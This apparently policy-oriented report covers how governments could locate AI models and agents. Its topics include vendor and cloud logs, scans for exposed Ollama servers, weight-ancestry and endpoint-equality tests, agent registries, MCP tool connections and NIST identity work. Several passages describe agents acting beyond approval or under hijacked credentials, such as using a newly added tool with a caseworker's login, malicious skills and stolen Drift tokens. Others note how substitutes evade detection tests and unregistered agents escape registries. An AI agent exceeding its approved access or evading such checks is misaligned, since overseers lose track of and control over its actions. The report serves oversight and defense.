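The vendor is the best party to ask, because it deals with both the agency and the cloud company. The cloud company sees only the vendor's account, however many customers the vendor has. To connect a particular caseworker to a particular data center, someone would have to match the vendor's logs with the cloud company's, either by time or by an identifier that both recorded. The agency may have no right to see the cloud company's logs, because its contract is only with the vendor.

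Privacy terms can limit these records. A provider may promise to delete prompts soon after answering them, or never to store them. An official could still locate a model from the account, model name, time and data center, which the provider can keep after deleting the text. But if the promise covers all records of a request, the official will have nothing to search. Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It acknowledged that the policy had "real costs" with customers. If the company kept the data for only those 30 days, an official who asked in December about a request from June would still be too late.

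The developer of a model on an isolated government network may receive no logs from it. In that case, only the network's operator can tell what is running. For example, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts sent to the military's version of Claude.

Model names in logs can also be misleading. When Fable 5's safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A vendor that logs only the name of the model it requested would record Fable 5 for an answer that Opus 4.8 generated. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, so a search for "Fable 5" alone would miss the partners who use that model as Mythos 5.

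### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the company received an export-control order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. By then Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

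The order didn't require that. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company could be sure of excluding every foreign national only by excluding everyone. An account can show who pays for a service, but not the citizenship of the person typing. A company's account might serve thousands of employees, and a vendor's account might serve the employees of hundreds of other companies.

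On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Anthropic said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible", so resale apparently added a step.

Anthropic could therefore withdraw a hosted model from what it described as hundreds of millions of people without knowing where any of them were, but it couldn't withdraw the model from only the people named in the order. An order to cut off defense contractors could cause the same problem if some of them reached the model through vendors.

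Anthropic could lack records of its customers' nationalities and still know other things about them. Software companies seldom have a reason to ask about nationality, but they usually need a business customer's name to send a bill. The partial return of Mythos 5 also shows that Anthropic could grant access organization by organization, at least for a model with few customers.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans for nearly three weeks. But every vendor and reseller would also have to check its users, and together they would collect sensitive information about a huge number of people to prepare for an order that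 may never come. Recording which organizations use a model, and through which vendor, would be far less intrusive and would provide most of the information an inventory is meant to hold.

### Looking for copies on an agency's own machines

An agency can search its own disks for model files, since many open-weight models come in one of a few standard formats. In the safetensors format, each file begins with a header that lists the names and shapes of its blocks of weights (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). A scanner can quickly read the header and recognize a language model without running it.

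The header isn't enough to identify the model, because separately trained models can have the same layout. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same layout as Meta's Llama but different weights. The agency would next compare the file's exact fingerprint with a list of known ones and, if none matched, test whether the model was derived from a known one. Even a certain match shows only that the file is there, not that anyone has run it.

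Network logs are better evidence of use. A firewall can typically record the address a computer contacted, the time and the amount of data, though encryption hides the prompt and the model's name. The log would show the cloud company for the agency's commercial summarizing service and the vendor for the document tool. Neither entry would identify a model, and traffic to the open-weight model on the agency's own server might never reach the firewall.

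The agency can find that server by scanning its internal network. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests on port 11434 (a port is a numbered channel for network traffic). It answers a simple request with a list of its available models. Federal agencies already have to scan their networks for devices every week, so adding this request would probably take little extra work.

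### Scanning the whole internet

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same from outside in *Ollama in the Wild*. Every day from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026, their software looked for Ollama servers on port 11434 at every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. Wherever Ollama responded, the software requested the list of models and, from the second week, the program's version, but it never sent a prompt. Collection failed completely on three days.

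Over the year they found servers at 152,137 addresses, but on the last day only 16,059 answered. About 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five days. Some of these servers were probably short-lived tests. Others may have stayed up and changed address, in which case the total counts them more than once.

Two other groups published counts that seem inconsistent because they cover different periods. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with the scanning company Censys, counted every host (a computer reachable on the network) observed over 293 days. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted hosts on one day in September 2025.

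| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses over a year | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses on the last day | 16,059 |
| SentinelLABS | Hosts over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Censys | Hosts on one day | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same, without suspected decoys | About 10,600 |

Decoys are servers that researchers and security companies set up to attract attackers and record what they do. *OllamaDrama* (2026), an unrelated study with nearly the same name as Censys's article, deployed some that imitate Ollama. Censys suspected decoys because more than half of the hosts it found were in one Amazon network, and most of those offered 49 or more services, which is odd for a machine set up to run a model. Removing every host with more than 45 services halved the count. The cutoff is a guess, so the remaining count could still be somewhat too high or too low.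 Censys also sent two harmless questions to the remaining servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

Xu and colleagues scanned only port 11434, but more than a quarter of the servers Censys found were on other ports. Their scan also missed servers behind firewalls or login pages and those reachable only through IPv6, the newer addressing system. None of these counts includes models that run in other programs, such as vLLM or LocalAI. All three studies would miss a federal agency's server if it were properly secured. The studies are useful for finding carelessly exposed servers, but their counts can't be used to estimate how many copies of a model are running in total.

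Finding a server doesn't identify its owner either. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. For the rest, an address usually leads to an internet or hosting company, which would have to look up its customer. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for about 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations, so officials could ask those companies about nearly half of the observations, though several of the companies are outside the United States.

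The person running a server can choose its models' names. On the last day, the servers listed 5,643 different names. The name "llama3:latest" suggests what the model is, but someone scanning the servers has no way to know what is inside "forms-sorter-2".

### How many derivatives are there?

An official who searches for a model by name also has to search for its derivatives, the models made from it. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, a list that an agency updated once a year would be missing about 70,000 Qwen derivatives by the next update.

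Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba may have included models on other sites or used a looser definition of a derivative. Neither figure measures how many derivatives anybody runs. A derivative might have no users, or a thousand companies might have downloaded it.

Records of model ancestry are incomplete: more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to a measurement that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) built family trees from the information that uploaders had entered for 1.86 million models on the site. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 models in five generations, and some lines in other trees ran to nearly 40. If one parent in a line is missing, every later model is disconnected from the original.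 *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes inferring the missing history from the models' weights.

### Testing ancestry from the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that does this for one model at a time. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain close to its parent's. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, and their weights end up almost unrelated even if the models behave alike.

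The tool takes samples from the large blocks of weights in the suspect model, 32 runs of 16,384 numbers from each block it samples. It takes them from the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare them number by number with a possible parent's. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of numbers, their similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²).

The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A heavily compressed copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons into a probability of descent. It reports a match at 90% or above and labels anything between 50% and 90% unresolved. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, which takes about two minutes.

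To test the tool, Bin Adil and Aamir chose 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent model. They set two aside because the tool wasn't designed to give a firm answer on them. For the other 13, the tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It also gave no false matches on 107 pairs of unrelated models, where the highest score was 66%.

These are good results from a small test. With no false matches in 107 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence (the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁷ = 0.05). That bound assumes the pairs were independent, but they reused the same few models, so the real uncertainty is larger. A false-match rate of 2.8% would be tolerable for checking ten files on an agency's server. Across all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face, it could produce about 80,000 false matches for a single parent model. Bin Adil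 and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so they set the threshold high.

The tool can also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model. For one merged model whose creator had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, it first needed a list of possible source models, and it did not certify the model as a merge.

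At the benefits agency, someone had listed the fraud office's fine-tuned model only as "case scorer". Staff could run this test on the model's file to learn which model it came from. The test can't detect distillation, which needn't copy any weights. It can fail on models whose number of layers has changed, and someone determined to disguise a model's origin could defeat it. It also needs the file, so it doesn't help with a model on a vendor's server.

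### Testing what answers at an endpoint

An outsider who can only send prompts to a model has to judge it by its answers. One answer proves little, because a model can respond differently each time and different models can write the same sentence. But many answers form a statistical pattern, and officials can compare an unknown endpoint's pattern with that of a trusted copy.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a comparison in 2024 and called it model equality testing. *DiFR* (2025) describes it as a two-sample test, the standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data came from the same source. A tester collects answers to the same prompts from both places and scores the similarity of every pair of answers, for example by how many characters agree position by position. The distance between the two sets is then

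*D* = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the unknown set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If all three averages are 0.40, *D* is zero and the sets look alike. If answers from different sets agree less, averaging 0.35, *D* rises to 0.10. To find out whether 0.10 could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets, and calculates *D* again, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the random splits give a *D* that large, the two sources probably differ.

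The method needs no access to the weights, so the developer's official service can act as the trusted copy of a closed model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it that way to test eight combinations of reseller and model across three unofficial resellers. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's on two sets of test questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a model as genuine.

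The test soon proved to have two weaknesses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a substitute model supplied a fifth of the answers and the real model supplied the rest, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. The test could also report a difference between two honest providers of the same model because they ran it with different software.

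Later tests balance convenience and sensitivity differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but the tester must have the real model's weights to produce the reference answers, usually 100 for each prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its answer. If the provider discloses those probabilities, this can reveal that it has changed the model since the last check. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three e-mail services, and compares how often it picks each one. The test was run on nine OpenAI models, through both the official service and a reseller.

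*API-TAIL* (2026), from October, tackles both of the older test's weaknesses. It scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it:

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √Σ*σₜ*².

For each token *t*, *sₜ* measures how improbable the token is under the advertised model, *Hₜ* is the average of *sₜ* if that model were generating the text, and *σₜ*² is its variance. Answers from the real model should score around zero. An honest provider's settings tend to move all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for a general shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than any of 16 to 19 honest configurations would normally produce.

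The test flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. In the experiments with short answers, adapted versions of the two older tests never detected the main substitutes at that rate. *API-TAIL* did worst when the substitute was closely related to the original model. In one experiment with longer answers, it never detected an earlier release of the same model running on the developer's own platform.

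Failing one of these tests shows only that an endpoint differs from the trusted copy. The cause might be a different model, compression, fine-tuning or a hidden instruction. A result can also go out of date quickly. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a provider may send requests to different machines, or to differently compressed versions, from one period to the next.

### How many flags would be false?

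Suppose the government orders its suppliers to replace a banned model with Google's open-weight Gemma. The suppliers say that all 10,000 of their endpoints now run Gemma, but 100 still send a tenth of their requests to the banned model. Officials test every endpoint with *API-TAIL*, which needs Gemma's weights but not the banned model's.

*API-TAIL*'s results for Gemma depend on the kind of request. With ordinary requests and longer answers, it detected 100% of the substitutes (after rounding), and its highest false-alarm rate for any honest endpoint was 6.9%. With short answers and fixed settings, it detected the main substitute 89% of the time, and the highest false-alarm rate was 0.3%. Suppose the banned model is as easy to detect as that substitute and, pessimistically, that every honest endpoint has the highest false-alarm rate.

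| | Longer answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints using the banned model, correctly flagged | 100 | 89 |
| Endpoints using the banned model, missed | 0 | 11 |
| Honest endpoints, wrongly flagged (of 9,900) | 683 | 30 |
| All flags | 783 | 119 |
| Share of flags that are false | 87% | 25% |

With longer answers, the test correctly clears an honest endpoint 93% of the time, but about seven of every eight suppliers it flags have done nothing wrong. Honest endpoints outnumber dishonest ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 7% of them produces more flags than all the real cases together. The share of false flags would be even higher if the banned model were rarer.

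The test would still be worth running, because it would cost less than $1,600 in provider charges for all 10,000 endpoints and leave officials with 783 suppliers to question instead of 10,000. They could also retest the flagged endpoints with new prompts. If the errors were independent, a second round would leave about 47 wrongly flagged endpoints alongside the 100 correctly flagged ones, and a third would cut the 47 to about three.

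That works only for random errors. *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm figures exclude ten endpoints with unusual setups, such as very heavy compression or an added instruction that the provider had disclosed. An honest supplier with such a setup might fail every round, and officials would need its logs to find out why.

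## Can AI agents be inventoried?

Even a test that correctly identifies the model behind an endpoint can't show what the model is doing. That matters more when the model runs as an agent, because an agent can send e-mails, change records and approve payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the software around an agent's model into a "harness", which carries out the actions the model chooses, and a "scaffold", which supplies tools, memory and other services. Two agents that use the same model can therefore have very different powers.

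Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency asks an agent to check whether an appeal is complete. The agent starts one helper agent to read the medical records and another to compare dates. The first agent then finds a translation tool on the agency's document server and uses it on a letter in Spanish. The server didn't offer that tool when an official approved the agent. The agent opens every file with the caseworker's login. Six minutes later all the agents have stopped, and the logs may show only that the caseworker opened some files.

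People who manage AI agents commonly worry about agents that use a person's login. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026), who work for the AI governance software company Credo AI, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. They found that agents in large companies usually run with their creator's access. One of the practitioners, who works in health care, explained that if someone with access to patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, the colleague can get at the records through the agent. An inventory that lists the agent but not whose access it uses would not show this risk.

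### Definition, deployment and run

The word "agent" can refer to three things that an inventory might list:

- **Definition:** the agent's instructions, the model it calls, the tools it may use and the limits on its actions, usually stored in a few files.
- **Deployment:** a definition that an office has set up in a particular place, with an owner, credentials and access to particular data.
- **Run:** one execution of the agent on one task, from start to finish.

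A run is different from a running instance of a model. One model instance might serve hundreds of runs for different customers. The agent's software might also run on the agency's server while the model runs on a cloud company's machines, so "where is the agent running?" can have two correct answers.

Each unit is useful for a different job. If researchers find a fault in a model, officials can search the definitions for agents that call it. If an agent starts deleting files, officials need to find the deployment, because it has an owner they can contact and credentials they can revoke. To explain why a claimant received a strange letter, they need the record of the run that produced it.

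The deployment is probably the best unit for an inventory. It lasts for months, somebody is responsible for it, and it has known connections to other systems, like the payroll software that FISMA inventories were designed for. Each entry should point to the exact version of the agent's definition in use. Logs should record the individual runs, each marked with the deployment's identifier so that an investigator can match runs to deployments.

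### One agent over a year

Suppose the benefits agency approves one agent for checking appeals and sets it up in three regional offices. Each office gives it 40 appeals every working day, and the agent starts four helpers for each appeal. Over 250 working days, that makes

3 × 40 × 250 = 30,000 tasks, and 30,000 × (1 + 4) = 150,000 runs.

| Unit | Count for the year | What the agency could look up |
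|---|---|---|
| Definition | 1 | Model, instructions and permitted tools |
| Deployment | 3 | Owner, credentials and data in each office |
| Run | 150,000 | What the agent or helper did on one appeal |

If each run lasts six minutes, the 150,000 runs total 15,000 hours. Spread evenly over 2,000 working hours, they average 7.5 agents running at a time. An employee who listed every running agent at noon each working day would catch about 1,900 of the runs, or 1.25%, and would catch none by listing them at midnight instead.

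The table's count of one definition depends on who writes the helpers' instructions. If developers wrote instructions for four kinds of helper in advance, the agency could reasonably count five definitions. But the main agent might write the instructions itself, with a new set for each appeal. The 120,000 helper runs could then use thousands of different sets of instructions, none of which existed when the official approved the agent. The agency can't list those in advance, but it can list the main agent's permission to start helpers, with limits on how many it may start, which tools they get and how long they may run.

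### Tool connections as interfaces

For agents, FISMA's requirement to identify interfaces between systems matters more than its requirement to list the systems. An agency may never decide whether an agent counts as a system, but the agent's software runs inside some system, and the agency must identify that system's connections to others. Those connections also reveal a good deal about risk, because an agent that can only read one database is much less dangerous than the same agent with access to e-mail and payments.

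The difficulty is that an agent's connections can change during a task, while the law requires only an annual update. Many of them now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, describe it as a consistent way for agents to discover and use outside tools, data and services. The owner of a tool runs a program called an MCP server, and the agent's software connects to it:

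1. The agent's software asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each tool.
3. The software passes the list to the model.
4. The model chooses a tool, the software sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

Developers like this arrangement because they don't have to write new code for every tool. But a server's owner can add a tool, and agents can start using it without the agency changing anything. In the 2025 versions of the protocol, a server could notify an agent's software during a session that its list of tools had changed.

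Suppose the agency's exchange agreement covers a supplier's document server that can search and translate. The supplier then adds a tool that e-mails documents to any address. The inventory still correctly shows one connection to one server, but the agent can now send medical records out of the agency. The statute doesn't define "interface", so an agency could treat the tool as a new interface or as part of the old one. Treating it as new would be more useful because the tool determines what can leave the system.

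Listing every connection in the inventory would be impractical. If each run in the appeals example opened three connections, the agency would have 450,000 in a year, though perhaps to only six servers. It could instead list the six servers and the tools it permits on each, have its software refuse all others, and record individual connections only in its logs. MCP helps because tools that use it have names in a standard format that software can check and record. But an MCP server can run on the same computer as the agent, and a network log would then miss the connection.

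Agents can also gain abilities from downloads. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026) cites an analysis of ClawHub, a marketplace where people share "skills" for agents. The security company Koi found that 824 of about 10,700 skills were malicious, and some of those 824 secretly gave their creators access to whatever the agent could reach. An employee who installed one of these would have given an outsider that access without changing the agent's name or inventory entry.

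Some tools are agents that belong to other companies. One practitioner interviewed by Elsayed and Jones worried that a supplier's agent could reach a fourth or fifth company through MCP without permission. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. An agency can keep a full inventory only where it governs every agent. For a supplier's agents, it can record where its own connection ends and use the contract to require more information, but on the open internet it may not have a contract.

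### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as the guidance is called, includes several recommendations that amount to an agent inventory:

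- Give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates.
- Keep a trusted registry of agents and compare it periodically with the agents that are live.
- Refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry.
- Allow only approved tools and versions, and log their use.
- Stop agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

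Comparing the registry with live agents is the most useful of these for finding agents, because it can reveal both unregistered agents and entries for agents that no longer exist. But the guidance doesn't define "periodically", and a daily comparison would miss nearly 99% of the runs in the appeals example. The agency would do better to have its software create a registry entry whenever it issues a key to a helper, so that the registry closely matches the live agents.

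The guidance acknowledges that operators can't always see when an agent starts other agents, and that tools may act outside the part of the system that operators monitor. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agency that followed this recommendation would have a shorter inventory, because it would not let an agent read claimants' medical records.

The federal guidance on AI agents only recommends knowing what an agent can reach. CISA can give civilian agencies binding orders, as it did when it required weekly network scans, but this guidance isn't one. *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, by Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope, overstates the guidance by calling this knowledge "a named federal security requirement".

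### NIST's work on agent identity

In March 2026, Siskind and two colleagues at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told NIST that its control catalog assumes agencies can attribute each action to a particular actor. That becomes very difficult when agents create other agents. The three urged NIST to publish interim guidance for agencies already using agents while it developed adapted sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

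In NIST's February concept paper on identity, Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organizations. The first question is close to the choice between deployments and runs. An agency could give each deployment a permanent identity and each run a temporary one that names its deployment.

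The paper proposes building on existing standards. One of these, OAuth, lets software present a token, a kind of digital pass, instead of a person's password. An extension allows the token to name both the person and the software acting for them. The log in the caseworker's example could then show that an agent opened the files on the caseworker's behalf. Another standard, SPIFFE, issues cryptographic identities to running software and could do so for individual runs. A third, SCIM, creates, updates and cancels identities across several systems, which would help an official shut down a deployment everywhere at once.

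NIST plans to begin with agents inside an organization and address those from untrusted outside sources later. That order is sensible, but it postpones the case of suppliers' agents calling each other.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on NIST's next steps scheduled for November 10. NIST staff meanwhile began a series of posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The planned end product is a practice guide with worked examples, which would be optional for agencies.

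Agencies may each identify agents in their own way. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, August 2026) cites the intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity. If the benefits agency's agent requests a claimant's records from the tax authority, the tax authority can't look up the agent in a common registry.

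### Identifiers that outsiders could check

In a 2024 paper, *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and co-authors proposed a broader system in which each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to find out, for example, whether the system had a safety certificate or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They compared this with an aircraft identifier, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 but also leads to information about other 747s. An agent's identifier would similarly connect a run to the agent's definition.

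Chan and his co-authors considered identifiers most worthwhile where AI could have large effects, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts people. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent has reason to want an identifier, and could refuse requests that lack one. Officials could compile a list of agents from identifiers only if the companies issuing them kept records and let officials search those records. This would raise privacy questions if the identifiers could be traced to individual users.

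Voluntary disclosure has supplied little of this information. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, it found no published results from the developer's own safety tests. Most also had no documented practice of telling websites or other people that they were AI, and some browser agents sent websites the same identifying text as an ordinary browser. Because the index covers products rather than individual deployments, even a perfect version couldn't show which agencies use them.

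### Three designs from 2026

Three research papers from 2026 go beyond a list. They address different parts of the problem, and none reports a trial in a government agency.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes "Inventory-as-Code" for financial institutions, which already keep inventories of their statistical models. Under the proposal, an agent can't run unless the inventory marks it as validated, even if staff have installed it. Software scans agents' configuration files on a schedule and whenever they change. For each agent, it records the model's name and version, the tools, a fingerprint of the instructions, and any dependencies on other agents. The riskiest agents must then pass security tests and supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring.

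If an agent fails a check, the inventory also blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents that depended on the failed one and left the other ten running. The rule guarantees that result, so the simulation mainly confirms that the code follows the rule. It doesn't show whether a bank or an agency could tolerate the stoppage. For example, one faulty document reader might stop six agents that handle benefit payments, and staff would need a way to keep paying people.

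The design's main advantage over an annual list is that a blocked agent is hard to overlook. Its main weakness is that it relies on developers to declare each agent's dependencies. If a configuration file omits a dependency, the inventory won't block the agent when that dependency fails.

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) separates the configuration that an organization approves from each run of it. Every agent, instruction, tool and model gets its own entry with fixed versions, and the entries record which depend on which. Developers build agents with different software kits, which describe the same parts in different ways, so without these entries an official looking for one model would have to search each kit's files separately.

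Quessadda-Vial, of the consulting firm PwC, built a working prototype that translates configurations from three kits, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, into one format. In the configurations tested, the translation preserved the information needed to trace dependencies and manage changes. The prototype also passes warnings from a faulty part to everything that depends on it. A warning's severity can rise but never fall during this process, so the calculation must end. For example, 20 parts with four severity levels allow at most 20 × 3 = 60 increases. This proof is about the method, and it holds only if the recorded dependencies are right.

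*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes the third design, a bill of materials that lists what an agent may do, whereas an ordinary AI bill of materials lists its parts. The format records the agent's tools, credentials, memory, level of autonomy, need for human approval, and power to delegate to other agents. An official could use it to see that the appeals agent may read medical records but needs a person's approval to send a letter.

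Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, and it fitted all of them. Seven of the 13 combined considerable autonomy with powerful tools. The researchers then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified the type of change every time. This is a useful check to run before installing a new version of an agent. But they changed only the records, so the test can't show whether anyone would notice a live agent gaining a permission that nobody recorded. They also reported that their format showed 100% of the risk categories they modeled, against 10.5% for a list of software parts. That comparison isn't very informative, since a list of software parts isn't meant to record permissions.

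### Approved agents that misbehave and unapproved ones that hide

A fair objection to registries is that registration proves an agent's identity but not how it will behave. In one scenario from the Five Eyes guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, inherits the agent's broad access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted identity.

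In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations, according to Kovalsky. A registry would have listed Drift as an approved agent throughout the attack. The registry might still have limited the damage, because organizations that knew where they had connected Drift, and to what, could have canceled the tokens sooner. Preventing the theft or spotting it early would have required tighter permissions and better monitoring.

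The other objection is that nobody registers the agents officials most need to find. An employee who builds an agent to get through a backlog has no reason to fill in a form, and an attacker won't register one.

Defenders of registries reply that an agency can enforce registration instead of relying on goodwill. An agent needs data and a model's answers, and the agency controls many of the places it gets them. The agency can set its databases to reject any software that lacks a registered key. It can also block direct connections to model providers and route all such traffic through a gateway that passes only requests with a registered identifier. An unregistered agent would then stop working until its builder registered it.

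This is a strong reply for agents that use an agency's servers. It is weaker for an agent that controls an employee's browser with the employee's login, because the database treats the agent as an ordinary user. A gateway, like the firewall blocks on Claude, also misses a supplier's agent running on the supplier's machines. It also misses an open-weight model on a laptop, which can work on any files the employee has already saved there.

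Nobody has a good count of the unapproved agents in federal agencies. Elsayed and Jones described companies with thousands of agents and too little monitoring, but their evidence came from interviews, and their employer sells a remedy. In a May 2026 survey sponsored by Netskope, which also sells security software, 24% of 275 federal technology and security leaders rated their visibility into the connections through which AI software acts as high or complete. These self-ratings suggest that many agencies would struggle to compare a registry with their live agents, but they can't be used to estimate how many agents are hidden.

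Practitioners nonetheless agreed almost unanimously that a registry should come first. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one told Elsayed and Jones. The number of agents registered will depend partly on how long registration takes. If an employee can register an agent and get it a limited login in five minutes, they have little reason to let it use their own. But approval for ordinary software can take months, and if it takes that long for agents, some employees will use them without registering them.

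## What would a record have to contain to locate AI models and agents?

An agency could keep accurate lists of its systems, AI uses and agents but might still not know which systems depend on a particular model, because an entry in one list seldom points to the matching entry in another. Adding a list of models wouldn't solve this, since a model has no single owner or fixed boundary. The agency would do better to keep FISMA's systems as the main entries, because each has an accountable official, and link each system to the models it uses.

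### Entries and links

The result would be a graph, which in mathematics means a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. This one needs five kinds of node:

- **Weights:** a particular model file, with its name, version, developer and, if anyone has access to the file, its fingerprint.
- **Endpoint:** a model's address, or a vendor's tool that passes requests on to a model.
- **System:** a FISMA system, under the identifier the agency already uses.
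- **Supplier:** the company or office that runs an endpoint.
- **Use:** a purpose, as in the AI use case inventory.

Three kinds of link join them:

- **"Derived from"** runs from a set of weights to the earlier weights it inherited.
- **"Served by"** runs from weights to the endpoint that offers them, and from the endpoint to its supplier.
- **"Called by"** runs from an endpoint to whatever sends it requests, either another endpoint or an agency system. If the caller is a system, the link also names the use, because one system may call several models for different purposes.

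A distilled model would get no "derived from" link, but staff could note its teacher in its entry.

Each link also needs a start date, an end date once it stops, the date someone last confirmed it, and the name of whoever supplied the information. Staff would keep old links instead of deleting them. If researchers found in December that a model had been misreading medical records since March, officials could look up which systems had used it in those months.

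The agency can enter each agent deployment as an endpoint, so this record doesn't need a sixth kind of node for agents. A deployment fits as an endpoint because it receives tasks from employees and other software and sends requests to models and tools. The agent that checks appeals in three regional offices would add three endpoints, and its 150,000 runs would stay in the logs.

### Where is model M running?

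Suppose the benefits agency's form sorter is a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model, M. The vendor of the agency's document tool uses the original M, which it reaches through a cloud company. The agency uses the document tool in two of its systems. Seven rows describe all of this, with each endpoint's supplier given beside it:

| | From | Link | To | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
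| 1 | forms-sorter-2 | derived from | M | Agency |
| 2 | forms-sorter-2 | served by | Forms server (agency) | Agency |
| 3 | M | served by | Cloud endpoint (cloud company) | Cloud company |
| 4 | Cloud endpoint | called by | Document tool (vendor) | Vendor |
| 5 | Forms server | called by | Case management, to sort forms | Agency |
| 6 | Document tool | called by | Case management, to read medical records | Agency |
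| 7 | Document tool | called by | Hearings system, to summarize transcripts | Agency |

An official who wants to know where M is running can have software search the links:

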